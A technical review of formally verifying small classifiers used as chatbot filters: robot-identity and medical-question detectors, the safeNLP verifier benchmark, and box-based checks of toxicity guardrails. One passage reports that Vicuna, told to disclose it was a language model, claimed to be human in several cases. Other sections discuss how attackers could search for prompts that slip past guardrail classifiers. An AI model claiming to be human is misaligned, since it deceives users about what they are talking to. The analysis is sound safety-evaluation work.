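| Encoder and network (robot questions) | Proved regions | Proved regions with a wrong-class sentence | Share of proved regions (%) | Wrong-class sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
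| 22 million, baseline, filtered | 87 | 1 | 1.1 | 27 |
| 22 million, adversarial, unfiltered | 541 | 1 | 0.2 | 72 |
| 22 million, adversarial, filtered | 744 | 3 | 0.4 | 101 |
| 1.3 billion, adversarial, filtered | 383 | 2 | 0.5 | 27 |
| 2.7 billion, adversarial, filtered | 395 | 1 | 0.3 | 18 |

The corrected rate for the best network is 0.4%, more than four times the published figure but still low. If there were 2,890 regions, as other totals in the article imply, the rate would be about 0.5%. Filtering raised the count from one to three, but the counts are too small to show that it made the problem worse, or to rank the networks. Filtering also increased the number of proved regions, so there were more places to find an error.

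The wrong-class sentences were concentrated in very few regions, as the last column shows. In the second row, a single region contained 72 of them. Each negative sentence has at most 16 altered versions, so the 72 came from at least five different originals. The region is probably unusually wide, perhaps because a stray paraphrase stretched it.

### Why the test was likely to find few errors

A proved region can contain a wrong-class sentence only if the network misclassifies it, since the proof would fail if the network classified even one such sentence correctly.

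The test sentences were altered versions of negative sentences from the training data. The network had learned to classify the originals as negative, and it will usually classify an original with one typing error the same way. Any region that contains a variant classified as negative fails verification, so it is not counted. A fairer test would use altered versions of negative sentences that the network had never seen, especially sentences written to resemble identity questions, like those that Gros and colleagues collected from crowdworkers.

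The regions also contain few new sentences of any kind. Judging from its totals, the coverage test seems to have counted mostly sentences that the researchers had used to draw the regions. If so, the proved regions in the second row contained at least about 1,000 altered robot questions that came from other regions' originals, and 72 altered negatives from a test set of similar size. So up to about 7% of the outside sentences that fell into proved regions belonged to the wrong class. This rough estimate is more useful than the published percentage because it measures how likely a new sentence in a proved region is to be of the wrong class.

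The zero for medical questions comes from an easier test, because the negative sentences there are random Reddit questions. Vicuna also produced only 1,137 usable paraphrases of them, so 91% of the test sentences differ from their originals only by typing errors or word changes. The result shows, unsurprisingly, that small changes to an unrelated question don't move it into a medical region.

### Paraphrases that changed class were not counted

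The test also left out paraphrases of positive questions that had lost their original meaning, which are a likely source of wrong-class sentences. Casadio and colleagues took all their test sentences from the negative class, while a paraphrase such as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" kept its positive label even though the label was wrong. If the region is unfiltered, such a paraphrase is certain to be inside, because the researchers drew the box around it.

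The human check makes it possible to estimate how many regions this affects. Vicuna produced an average of 4.2 paraphrases per robot question. If 20% of them have the wrong label and the errors are independent, the share of regions with at least one wrong-class paraphrase is

$$1 - (1 - 0.2)^{4.2} \approx 0.61$$

With the other annotator's 24%, the share of affected regions is about 68%. The errors are probably not independent, since an oddly worded question may cause Vicuna to make errors in every paraphrase. In the extreme case, where each question's paraphrases are either all wrong or all right, the share is 20% to 24%, which is still about a hundred times the 0.2% in the table.

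The share of wrong-class sentences is probably lower in proved regions, because a paraphrase far from the others widens the box and makes it harder to prove. Filtering should lower the share further, since it removed a third of the robot paraphrases and may have removed many of the wrong-class ones. But the annotators' ratings aren't broken down by whether a sentence passed the filter, so there is no estimate for the filtered regions. Matching the existing ratings with the similarity scores would provide one without new annotation.

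### Whether the errors can be removed or tolerated

Casadio and colleagues conclude that the problem exists but is less severe than one might fear. They note that the errors occur in only a few regions, which a developer could in theory remove, and that some errors may reflect noisy labels in the robot dataset. Removing three of the 744 regions would indeed lose almost nothing. But a developer can only remove regions that a test has identified, and this test could not identify the ones containing stray paraphrases.

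They also argue that a filter can tolerate false alarms, following their "better be safe than sorry" principle. The argument holds for the regions they verify, where a wrong-class sentence can't lead to a missed question. How much false alarms matter in practice depends on how a chatbot uses the filter.

Stray paraphrases may also cause false alarms outside the proved regions, because region-based adversarial training teaches the network to flag everything in a box they stretch, even if the proof later fails. But on altered test sentences for the robot task, filtering the paraphrases only reduced the share of flagged sentences that were negative from 18.8% to 17.1%. Either they are not the main cause of false alarms, or the filter leaves too many stray paraphrases in place.

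People could read the paraphrases and remove those of the wrong class before anyone draws the regions. Vicuna generated 12,223 for the robot questions, and at ten seconds each, one person could check them all in about 34 hours. The annotators would first need clearer instructions on what counts as asking about identity, or they would still disagree about which sentences to remove.

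## The two classifiers as a test for verification software

Nearly all the verified shares above come from two programs, Marabou and ERAN, which Casadio's team ran. In 2024 the team turned the two classifiers into a benchmark called safeNLP and entered it in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for neural network verifiers. Seven tools attempted the same verification queries, and their results help separate the classifiers' weaknesses from the software's.

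### What a query contains

*The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), includes the proposers' description of safeNLP. It has one network for robot questions and one for medical questions. Both have the same layout as the networks in the main experiments and went through region-based adversarial training. Each region is a box around the typing errors, word changes and Vicuna paraphrases of one question.

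The proposers drew 1,080 boxes at random and allowed 20 seconds for each, for a total of six hours, the competition's limit for one benchmark. A script in the *safeNLP* repository draws the sample from a seed. Teams had to finalise their tools' settings before the organisers published the final queries.

A query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. The network is in ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, and the specification is in a format called VNN-LIB. A VNN-LIB file describes what would count as a counterexample. For the two-dimensional worked example at the start, it could look like this:

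```
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)
(assert (>= X_0 0.2))
(assert (<= X_0 0.4))
(assert (>= X_1 0.6))
(assert (<= X_1 0.9))
(assert (<= Y_0 0.0))
```

X_0 and X_1 are the coordinates a and b, and Y_0 is the score. With the constant −1.5, no point meets all five conditions, so the claim is proved for the whole box. With −1.9, the corner (0.2, 0.6) meets all five, so the claim is false. A safeNLP query has the same form and contains no sentences or encoder. It has 60 limits on the 30 inputs and a condition that the wrong class scores at least as high as the right one.

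### What the tools settled in 2024

A tool earned 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for an undecided query, and it lost 150 points for a wrong answer. The last column below gives the number of remaining queries out of 1,080, including those that ended in a timeout, a crash or an answer of "unknown".

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Penalised | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
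| α,β-CROWN | 421 | 659 | 0 | 0 |
| nnenum | 321 | 642 | 1 | 116 |
| PyRAT | 277 | 586 | 0 | 217 |
| Marabou | 300 | 375 | 402 | 3 |
| NeVer2 | 161 | 466 | 0 | 453 |
| CORA | 266 | 269 | 0 | 545 |
| NNV | 166 | 165 | 0 | 749 |

α,β-CROWN settled every query and received a perfect score, but the classifiers did much less well. They misclassified at least one point in 61% of the boxes.

This helps to explain the unproved regions in the journal article, where a failed proof could mean either a misclassified point or a timeout. If the sample contains the two tasks in proportion to their numbers of regions, about three quarters of the queries concern robot questions. At its best rates for combined regions, 21.89% for robot questions and 73.47% for medical ones, Marabou would then prove about 35% of the sample, compared with the 39% that α,β-CROWN proved. Timeouts therefore probably account for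 only a small part of the regions Marabou left unproved, and most of them contain a misclassified point.

An undecided query gives little evidence about whether the property holds in a box. NNV left 749 queries undecided, and its results alone could not separate the 255 that α,β-CROWN proved from the 494 it refuted.

Most of the verified shares in the article depend on Marabou, so its 402 penalties need explaining. Brix and colleagues count both wrong answers and missing counterexamples as penalties. Marabou correctly refuted 375 of the 659 refutable queries, so it can have reported a false proof on at most the other 284. At least 118 penalties must therefore be for missing or invalid counterexamples. False proofs would raise a verified share, and false refutations would lower it. In Casadio and colleagues' comparison, α,β-CROWN proved more boxes than Marabou, so there is no sign of widespread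 false proofs there, but the comparison can't rule them out.

The organisers check a counterexample by running it through the network. They have no such check for a proof, so they accept it unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) names proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

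### The 2025 competition

The organisers used safeNLP again in 2025, with the same description, but scored the tools twice. In the second scoring, they accepted counterexamples that missed the required condition by no more than a millionth, because rounding errors had made some counterexamples work on one computer and fail on another. Under that scoring, α,β-CROWN received 1,600 points over 16 benchmarks. The best tool on each benchmark gets 100 points, so α,β-CROWN must have come first or tied for first on all of them, including safeNLP.

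α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 safeNLP queries in 2024, so the benchmark can no longer show that a new verifier proves more than the best existing one. It can still show that a tool is faster or that it gives wrong answers.

### The same boxes with different verifiers

Casadio and colleagues ran their own comparison on the medical network that was adversarially trained on Polyjuice regions. The regions in every row enclose the same Polyjuice rewrites, but those in the last row have a different shape.

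| Verifier | Shape of region | Proved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Box | 88.41 |
| Marabou | Box | 82.24 |
| ERAN | Box | 57.36 |
| CORA | Box | 29.10 |
| CORA | Zonotope | 55.73 |

A zonotope consists of a centre c and a number of line segments $g_1, \dots, g_k$, each of which can be added or subtracted in any proportion up to its full length:

$$Z = \{\,c + e_1 g_1 + \dots + e_k g_k : -1 \le e_i \le 1\,\}$$

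In two dimensions, two segments give a parallelogram and three can give a hexagon. A box is a zonotope whose segments all run parallel to the axes. If sentences are spread along the diagonal of the unit square, a zonotope with centre (0.5, 0.5) and the single segment (0.5, 0.5) covers only that diagonal, with no need to rotate the data.

The last two rows of the table therefore report results on different problems. CORA was the same verifier when it was given zonotopes, but it had to prove a claim about a different set of points, presumably one with less empty space. If each zonotope lay inside the corresponding box, α,β-CROWN's proofs for the boxes would already cover at least 88.41% of the zonotopes.

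The four rows for boxes differ only in the verifier. α,β-CROWN proved that 88.41% of the boxes contain no misclassified points. If its proofs are correct, at least 59% of all the boxes contain no misclassified points but CORA failed to prove it.

### Why looser bounds lose proofs

Verifiers also use zonotopes for their internal estimates. A layer of weights turns a zonotope into exactly another zonotope. It usually slants a box, so a method that can only store boxes has to put a larger box around the result. At the hidden units, max(0, z) bends the zonotope, and the verifier has to enclose the bent shape in a new zonotope that includes some extra points.

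A network with one input x between −1 and 1 shows the effect. Suppose its score is

$$s = \max(0, x) - 0.3x + 0.1$$

and the claim is that s is always positive. The claim is true, since the score is lowest at x = 0, where it is 0.1. But different methods arrive at different lower limits:

| Method | Lower limit for s | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Separate interval for each term | −0.2 | Unknown |
| Zonotope | −0.1 | Unknown |
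| CROWN with its standard slope | −0.6 | Unknown |
| CROWN with a tuned slope | 0.1 | Proved |
| Separate cases for x above and below 0 | 0.1 | Proved |

The interval method adds the lowest values of max(0, x) and −0.3x, although the first requires x to be zero or negative and the second requires x = 1. The zonotope method accounts for the shared x, but has to replace max(0, x) with a band between x/2 and x/2 + 1/2. The lower edge of that band gives a lower bound of 0.2x + 0.1, which falls to −0.1 at x = −1.

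CROWN replaces the kink with a straight line below it and another above it. Any line αx with a slope α between 0 and 1 stays below max(0, x). The standard rule sets the slope to 1 here, which gives 0.7x + 0.1 and a lower limit of −0.6. A slope of 0.3 cancels the −0.3x and leaves exactly 0.1. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to the search for such slopes. When tuning the slopes is not enough, α,β-CROWN also splits the problem into cases, as Marabou does.

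The networks in safeNLP have up to 128 such kinks. Each one can make the estimate looser, so a proof is most likely to fail where the true lowest score is barely positive. Adversarial training can help by raising that score, without a change to the verifier.

*The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) presents Luna, a C++ program that computes bounds with tuned slopes but doesn't split cases. LeCates and Wu compared it with auto_LiRPA, the library that computes bounds in α,β-CROWN, on 1,046 safeNLP queries. Both produced bounds with an average width of 18.82, but Luna took 0.47 seconds per query, compared with 5.10 for auto_LiRPA.

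Most of that difference is start-up time. On networks with one or two layers and a single input, Luna took 0.53 seconds and auto_LiRPA about 4.8, so the calculation adds very little time on safeNLP. Both tools were slower on this benchmark in the graphics-processor experiments. Luna "finished" all 1,046 queries, but LeCates and Wu use that word for any analysis that ends within the time limit, even if the result is "unknown", so the count doesn't show how many queries were proved. The number of proofs can't be inferred from the width either, because a proof requires the whole range of possible score differences to be on the correct side of zero.

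### What a better verifier cannot change

In Casadio and colleagues' comparison, changing the verifier raises the share of boxes proved from 29.10% to 88.41% for the same classifier. A verified share is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the verifier and its time limit. If two studies used different verifiers, the one with the lower share may have the better classifier.

A stronger verifier can guarantee results for more sentences by verifying boxes that a weaker one left undecided. It doesn't change which sentences the boxes contain, so they still miss some phrasings and include some unrelated sentences, and the embedding gap stays the same.

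A better verifier can't add to the 421 proofs for the safeNLP networks, because the other 659 boxes contain misclassified points. Getting more proofs would require retraining the networks or changing the boxes.

### Whether a refuting point corresponds to a sentence

A refutation settles the query, but it does not show that the classifier gets any sentence wrong. The verifier may return any misclassified point in the box, whether or not it is near the embedding of a real sentence. Each box has 30 dimensions and contains at most 17 known sentences, so the point may well be far from all of them.

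Some refuted boxes probably do contain a misclassified sentence. After adversarial training on combined regions, the network for robot questions still missed 5.34% of altered test questions. If it missed the 16 altered versions in a box at the same rate, and independently of one another, the share of boxes with at least one miss would be

$$1 - 0.9466^{16} \approx 0.58$$

The real share is probably well below 58%, because misses tend to cluster (the network may get several versions of one awkward question wrong) and because the network trained on these boxes. Marabou left about 78% of the robot regions unproved even in the best case, so many of the refuted boxes probably contain no known sentence that the network gets wrong.

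Running each network on the sentences that define its refuted boxes would replace this estimate with a count. For boxes without a misclassified sentence, one could measure the distance from the refuting point to the nearest embedded sentence and compare it with the usual distance between two versions of the same question. This would give some idea of whether an unseen phrasing might be embedded near that point.

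A single refuting point also doesn't show how much of the box is misclassified. NNV's developers say in Kaulen and colleagues' report that it can compute the complete set of counterexamples for some networks. If that set filled only one corner that contained no sentences, the classifier's developer could cut off the corner and verify the rest of the box without losing any sentences.

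## Applying the method to toxicity guardrails in 2026

A guardrail classifier screens messages to and from a chatbot and blocks harmful ones. Developers mostly evaluate these classifiers by red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful messages past them. Kezins and colleagues object that red-teaming only shows that the attempted attacks failed. In May 2026, they drew boxes around toxic messages and checked whether three classifiers would flag every point inside. All three failed, which they describe as proof of "safety holes".

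### What changed from the earlier studies

Most of the boxes in the earlier studies enclosed one sentence and its perturbations. Kezins and colleagues instead enclose thousands of different toxic prompts and use no paraphrases. Their box is meant to represent toxicity as a whole or, when they first cluster the prompts, one kind of toxicity.

Casadio and colleagues trained a small network on top of an unchanged encoder, whereas Kezins and colleagues trained the language models themselves. They used BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters. They draw the boxes in the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers that its final layer produces for one token. They use the first token in BERT and the last token in the other two, because the hidden state at that position gathers information about the whole message. The list has 768 numbers in the standard small versions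 of BERT and GPT-2, and 4,096 in Llama.

The proof covers only the head, a single linear layer that turns these numbers into a score. In Llama, the head has about 4,100 parameters. The researchers also did not use region-based adversarial training, which had greatly raised the verified share in the earlier studies.

### Why one corner settles the question

The head multiplies each number by a weight, then adds the results and a constant b, called the bias, so the score of a point x is $z = w^\top x + b$. Because the score is linear, the formula for $z_{\min}$ given earlier finds its lowest value over a box, which always occurs at a corner. If that corner passes, so does every point in the box; otherwise, the corner is a counterexample.

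The classifier then applies a sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps the score $z$ to a value between 0 and 1, and flags the message if that value is above a threshold τ. Because the sigmoid is strictly increasing, $\sigma(z) > \tau$ holds exactly when $z > \ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$, so the verdict can be determined from $z$ without computing the sigmoid.

For example, take the score 2a − 3b + 1 on a box where a runs from 0.2 to 0.4 and b from 0.1 to 0.5. The lowest score is at a = 0.2 and b = 0.5, where it is 0.4 − 1.5 + 1 = −0.1. The sigmoid turns this into 0.475. The box passes with a threshold of 0.37 and fails with one of 0.48.

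### The data and the two thresholds

Kezins and colleagues trained the classifiers on AEGIS 2.0, a safety dataset, and tested them on 10,000 toxic and 100 benign records from ToxiGen, a machine-generated collection for detecting hate speech. To see how well the boxes capture toxicity, they built boxes from 9,900 of the toxic records and tested them on the other 100 and the benign ones. For verification, they built boxes that enclosed all 10,000 toxic records.

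They checked each box at two thresholds. The optimal threshold gives the best balance between catching toxic records and clearing benign ones. The pessimistic threshold is the lowest score of any toxic record in a test set of 100 toxic and 100 benign records, so the classifier catches all 100 toxic ones. The benign counts below follow from the published precision and recall.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
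|---|---|---|---|
| **Optimal threshold** | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Toxic test records flagged (of 100) | 86 | 85 | 100 |
| Benign test records flagged (of 100) | 6 | 25 | 3 |
| **Pessimistic threshold** | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Toxic test records flagged (of 100) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Benign test records flagged (of 100) | 59 | 83 | 3 |
| **Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic records** | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |

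### Every box configuration contained a counterexample

The researchers tried a single box around all the toxic records and several boxes around clusters. They found the clusters with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that groups points by density and does not require the number of clusters in advance. Every configuration contained a counterexample for every classifier at both thresholds. The paper reports one verdict per configuration, so it is unknown how many of the clustered boxes failed.

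To find out why, Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on the toxic records themselves. Several records scored far below the thresholds (last row of the table). In both published examples, the user's message lists stereotypes about a group of people. Kezins and colleagues conclude that the counterexamples are not just artefacts of oversized boxes.

The classifiers do have real failures, but ordinary testing on known toxic messages is enough to find them. The single box encloses all 10,000 records, so one misclassified record makes the box check fail, regardless of what happens at the box's corners. The experiment therefore gives little support to the researchers' argument that testing needs to be supplemented by verification.

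The clustered boxes leave slightly more room for doubt, because HDBSCAN assigns isolated points to no cluster and the misclassified records might all be among them. This is unlikely for BERT and GPT-2, whose clusters contain at least 500 and 350 records. If a classifier missed only 1% of the records and the misses were spread evenly, a cluster of 500 would have less than a 1% chance of containing no misses. Llama's clusters can be as small as 25 records, so its clustered boxes are the most likely place to find a counterexample that was not already among the known records.

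### Whether a better classifier could pass

If a classifier with a linear head flagged all 10,000 records correctly, it would also flag every point in their convex hull. Each point in the hull is a weighted average of the records, and its score before the sigmoid is the same weighted average of their scores, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them. Computing the hull took too much computation for Casadio and colleagues, but it isn't necessary here because testing the records is enough.

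The box could still fail, because its corners lie outside the hull. In a sample of 10,000 from a bell curve, the extremes are typically about 3.9 standard deviations from the average. If 768 independent directions contributed equally to the score, the lowest-scoring record would also be about 3.9 standard deviations below the average score. But the worst corner takes the extreme value in every direction at once, so its score would be 3.9 × √768, or more than 100, standard deviations below the average. Real directions do not contribute equally, so the true gap is smaller, but a classifier could still pass comfortably on every record and fail on the box.

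Earlier work had led researchers to expect this. Casadio and colleagues warned in the ANTONIO paper that "just naively drawing hyper-rectangles around some data points gives negative results". In the journal article, Casadio and colleagues assumed from the start that almost no network would pass verification on a box around a whole class.

A classifier that did pass might be worse, because it would have to flag every benign record in the box. Kezins and colleagues define precision as the share of benign records that stay outside the box, and they report 56% for GPT-2's single box, so 44 of the 100 benign records are inside. (Under the usual definition, precision would be about 65%.) At the optimal threshold, GPT-2 flags only 25 benign records. If both tests used the same 100, GPT-2 correctly lets through at least 19 of the benign records in the box, and each of these counts as a counterexample.

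The single box for Llama has the opposite problem. It caught only 23% of the held-out toxic records, compared with 83% for GPT-2. Kezins and colleagues infer that Llama spreads its representations of toxicity over a vast area, but the number of dimensions could explain much of the difference. By the rank argument used earlier for paraphrases, a new point falls within the range of 9,900 others with probability 9,899/9,901 in each dimension. If the dimensions were independent, the point would fall inside the box 86% of the time with GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 44% of the time with Llama's 4,096. The researchers also fitted the rotation to the same 9,900 records, which should further lower the share of new records that fall inside the box, especially for Llama.

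### Counterexamples that have no text

The check returns a corner of the box, and Kezins and colleagues write that it is "fundamentally impossible" to turn such a point back into a prompt. This could mean that no such prompt exists, or that one exists but nobody can find it.

An arbitrary point in a box almost certainly corresponds to no prompt. Prompts have limited length and a fixed vocabulary, so a model can produce only finitely many last hidden states, while a box contains infinitely many points. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) call the unreachable points "holes". They proved that steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed list of numbers to its internal state, almost surely moves the state into a hole. They therefore warn against treating successful steering as evidence that a prompt could have the same effect. The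 same warning applies to the corner of a box, because a "safety hole" there may be a point that no message can reach.

"Fundamentally impossible" is too strong for a state that does come from a prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts almost surely give different final states in decoder-only models, such as GPT-2 and Llama but not BERT. The final state alone therefore identifies the prompt in principle, although the paper leaves an efficient way of recovering the prompt from it to future work. The paper's algorithm needs the states at every position. It tries candidate tokens for the first position until one reproduces the observed state, then moves on to the second.

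Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used the states at every position and recovered 97.5% of 200 ten-token prompts exactly from GPT-2's last layer. A counterexample from the box check is the state at only one position, so neither method applies to it directly.

Any toxic prompt whose state lies in the part of the box that scores below the threshold will get past the classifier, so an attacker doesn't need to decode the corner. They can search through prompts instead, as red-teamers already do. The misclassified ToxiGen records are such prompts, and they show that real messages get through. The counterexamples alone show only that the classifier doesn't flag the whole box.

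### Gaussian mixtures as an alternative to boxes

Kezins and colleagues also tried a method that gives a percentage instead of a yes or no. They fitted a Gaussian mixture to the toxic records, which describes the points as a few overlapping bell-shaped clouds. Cloud c has a weight $\pi_c$, a centre $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which describes its width and slant.

Since the head is linear, it turns each cloud into an ordinary bell curve of scores, with mean $m_c = w^\top \mu_c + b$ and variance $s_c^2 = w^\top \Sigma_c w$. The share of the mixture that the classifier flags is then

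$$P = \sum_c \pi_c \left[\,1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau} - m_c}{s_c}\right)\right]$$

where Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t. The researchers call P "certified coverage", but it is a different measure from the coverage in the earlier studies.

| Share of the mixture flagged (%) | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 55 | 90 | 80 |
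| Pessimistic threshold | 100 | 98 | 80 |

According to the abstract, GPT-2 and Llama maintain robust coverage "across varying boundaries", while BERT's guarantees are volatile. But Llama's two thresholds are both 0.80, so its coverage could not have varied. A high share also doesn't show that a classifier is good, because P leaves out benign messages. GPT-2 has the highest share at the optimal threshold, 98%, but is the worst of the three at telling toxic from benign records. At that threshold it flags 83 of the 100 benign records, and a classifier that flagged everything would have a share of 100%.

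### What a probability under a fitted distribution guarantees

A proof over a box covers even the worst point in it, whereas P is the chance that the classifier flags a point drawn at random from the fitted clouds. P applies to real toxic messages only if the clouds describe them well, and it gives no guarantee against an attacker who chooses unusual ones.

For BERT, the researchers fitted a single Gaussian cloud with a full covariance matrix. This fit reproduces the mean and covariance of the data, so the certificate depends only on the mean and standard deviation of BERT's pre-sigmoid scores on the 10,000 records. The two published shares imply that the mean corresponds to a score of about 0.5 after the sigmoid, barely above the threshold of 0.48. Kezins and colleagues ran the classifiers on these records, so they could have counted how many BERT flags without using a bell curve, but they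 publish only the lowest scores.

The mixtures' predictions also differ from the ordinary test results. BERT flagged 86 of 100 toxic test records, while its mixture predicts 55. Llama flagged all 100, while its mixture predicts 80. If the test records were a random sample of the population the mixture describes, the chance of a gap as large as either one would be less than one in a million. So either the clouds fit badly or the test records are unrepresentative.

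Llama's three clouds may fit badly because they leave out correlations between dimensions. A full covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has over eight million separate entries, too many to estimate from 10,000 records. Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 and always move together. If the head adds them, the score has a variance of 4, and if it subtracts one from the other, the variance is 0. A model without correlations gives 2 in both cases, so the percentage can be too high or too low.

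The same experiment can also provide a guarantee that does not assume bell-shaped data. If 101 toxic records are drawn at random from the same source, each is equally likely to have the lowest score. So if a developer sets the threshold at the lowest score among 100 of them, the chance that the next one scores even lower is at most 1 in 101. For Llama, the classifier would miss at most about 1% of such records, on average over possible samples, while flagging 3 of 100 benign ones.

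This is the basic idea of conformal prediction, a statistical framework. *C-SafeGen* (October 2026) draws on it to certify the safety of generated text. The guarantee still covers only random draws from one source. A certificate against deliberate attacks needs an assumption about the attacker. For example, *SmoothLLM* defends a chatbot by altering characters in the prompt and combining the responses. Its original certificate assumes that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces that assumption with the gradual decline in success measured for two kinds of attack, so its certificate depends on new attacks behaving similarly.

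### Whether this was the first formal analysis of guardrails

Kezins and colleagues call their work "the first formal safety analysis of Guardrail Classifiers". They seem to be the first to apply the box method to toxicity filters, and to a model as large as Llama, although the proof covers only its last layer. The broader claim is doubtful because their definition of guardrail classifiers includes rule-based systems and filters on a chatbot's inputs, and the classifier for medical questions was designed as such a filter. In the ANTONIO paper, which Kezins and colleagues credit with the box construction, Casadio and colleagues had already named "filter models" as a useful target for verification.

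*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes an earlier guarantee for a safety filter that works directly on text. Its procedure, erase-and-check, deletes tokens from a prompt, runs a filter on the shortened versions and blocks the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker disguises a harmful prompt by adding a limited number of tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original prompt, so the procedure catches disguised prompts at least as often as the filter catches the originals. The experiments used filters built on Llama 2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Unlike a box, this guarantee applies to every prompt an attacker can make by adding tokens within that limit, including ones nobody has embedded, but it does not cover rewording of the harmful request itself.

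## Using a certified classifier as a filter in front of a chatbot

Casadio and colleagues doubt that verifiers will ever catch up with the growth of large language models, so they propose verifying a small classifier and placing it in front of the chatbot as a filter. If the filter detects a question about the chatbot's identity or a medical question, the system sends the message to a rule-based program with a fixed reply. All other messages go to the language model.

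Casadio and colleagues recommend that the filter flag every message that the classifier assigns to the class, including messages outside the proved regions, because many genuine questions lie there.

### Three messages through the filter

Suppose a user types "Are you a ronot?" and the embedding falls inside a proved region. The encoder produces 384 numbers, the fixed reduction leaves 30, and the classifier flags the result. The proof guarantees only that last step. The user gets a truthful answer only if the developer deployed the encoder and reduction that the proof assumed, the program routes the message correctly, and the fixed reply is true. If the developer switches to a newer encoder, every embedding changes and the developer has to redo all the proofs.

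Suppose a second user types "Am i texting to a real human?" and the classifier flags it, even though it lies outside every proved region. This user gets the same reply as the first user. Nobody had proved that the classifier would flag this question, and the developer's only reason to expect it is that the classifier caught most of the questions in a test.

A third user types "please tell me you are a person", which BERT confidently misclassified in experiments by Gros and colleagues. If the filter misses it too, the message goes to the language model. The proofs don't cover the model's answer, which depends on its training and the developer's instructions. If the filter misses a medical question, the language model answers it.

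The filter also classifies each message separately. If someone writes "I asked for a real person" and then "so, are you one?", the second message is a clear question only when read with the first. A question at the end of a long complaint about a late parcel may also embed far from the short questions that define the regions. After the fixed reply is sent, the language model resumes answering and could contradict it.

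### How well the classifiers perform

Two measures describe a filter's mistakes. Precision is the share of flagged messages that belong to the class, and recall is the share of messages in the class that the filter flags. With TP for correct flags, FP for false alarms and FN for misses,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

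A footnote in the journal article swaps the definitions of precision and recall, but the results use the usual definitions. With these, the baseline network's figures on robot questions imply an accuracy of 93.6%, consistent with the 93.57% in the earlier experiments. With the swapped definitions, they would imply 93.3%.

Casadio and colleagues first tested whether a chatbot could detect both kinds of query without a filter. They instructed Vicuna to reply only "I am a large language model" to any question about its "agency", and to reply normally otherwise. They gave it a similar instruction for medical questions. The table compares Vicuna with the trained classifiers, in percent.

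| | Robot: precision | Robot: recall | Robot: F1 | Medical: precision | Medical: recall | Medical: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna with instructions | 51.7 | 58.4 | 54.8 | 59.0 | 70.2 | 64.1 |
| 22 million, baseline | 95.7 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 95.2 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| 22 million, adversarial | 85.0 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 93.4 | 97.4 | 95.3 |
| 1.3 billion, baseline | 96.2 | 87.3 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 88.1 | 90.0 |
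| 1.3 billion, adversarial | 63.0 | 99.8 | 77.2 | 84.4 | 96.3 | 89.4 |
| 2.7 billion, baseline | 96.7 | 87.3 | 91.8 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 91.2 |
| 2.7 billion, adversarial | 60.2 | 99.8 | 75.1 | 86.0 | 96.6 | 91.0 |

Vicuna did worse than a filter that flags everything. Half of the sentences in the robot test set are "are you a robot?" questions, so flagging all of them gives a precision of 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 67%. Flagging everything in the medical test set gives an F1 of about 65%. Vicuna also said it was human in at least five cases, and in some medical replies it declined to give advice and then gave it.

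The comparison is weak, though. API errors left about 40% of Vicuna's answers empty, and Casadio and colleagues excluded them. The instruction also used "agency", an odd word for whether one is a machine, so Vicuna may not have understood it. Vicuna dates from 2023, so its scores provide very little evidence of what a chatbot can do in 2026.

Adversarial training raised recall with every encoder, but it cut precision on robot questions to about 60% with the two larger ones. This is somewhat worse than the F1 score suggests. With the largest encoder, the network missed about one of the 510 test questions and wrongly flagged about 337 of the 510 negative sentences. Casadio and colleagues call this encoder a great choice for developers who want high recall and don't need verification, but the worst choice for those who need verification, because its precision is low. But false alarms annoy users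 just as much whether or not developers verify the network.

### False alarms when identity questions are rare

Half of the sentences in the robot test ask about identity or come close to it. In real conversations the share is surely much smaller, and precision depends heavily on it. If a share p of all messages belongs to the class, and the filter has recall r and flags a share f of the other messages, then

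$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,r}{p\,r + (1-p)\,f}$$

The adversarially trained network with the small encoder has a recall of 98.6% and flags about 17% of the negative test sentences. If one message in a thousand asked about identity and these rates held, the filter would raise about 176 false alarms for every question it caught. The false positive rate should be lower in practice, because many of the test sentences resemble identity questions and ordinary messages are easier to classify. But even a 1% rate would produce about ten false alarms for each question caught. Running the classifier on a day of ordinary chat logs would measure the actual rate without a verifier.

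Casadio and colleagues accept false alarms as an inconvenience, but how inconvenient they are depends on what the system does next. Replying "I am a chatbot" does no harm when someone asks "are you a doctor?", but it leaves a request for a film about robots unanswered. A developer could avoid most of this problem by adding the disclosure to the language model's reply instead of replacing it, although the model could then contradict the disclosure in the same message.

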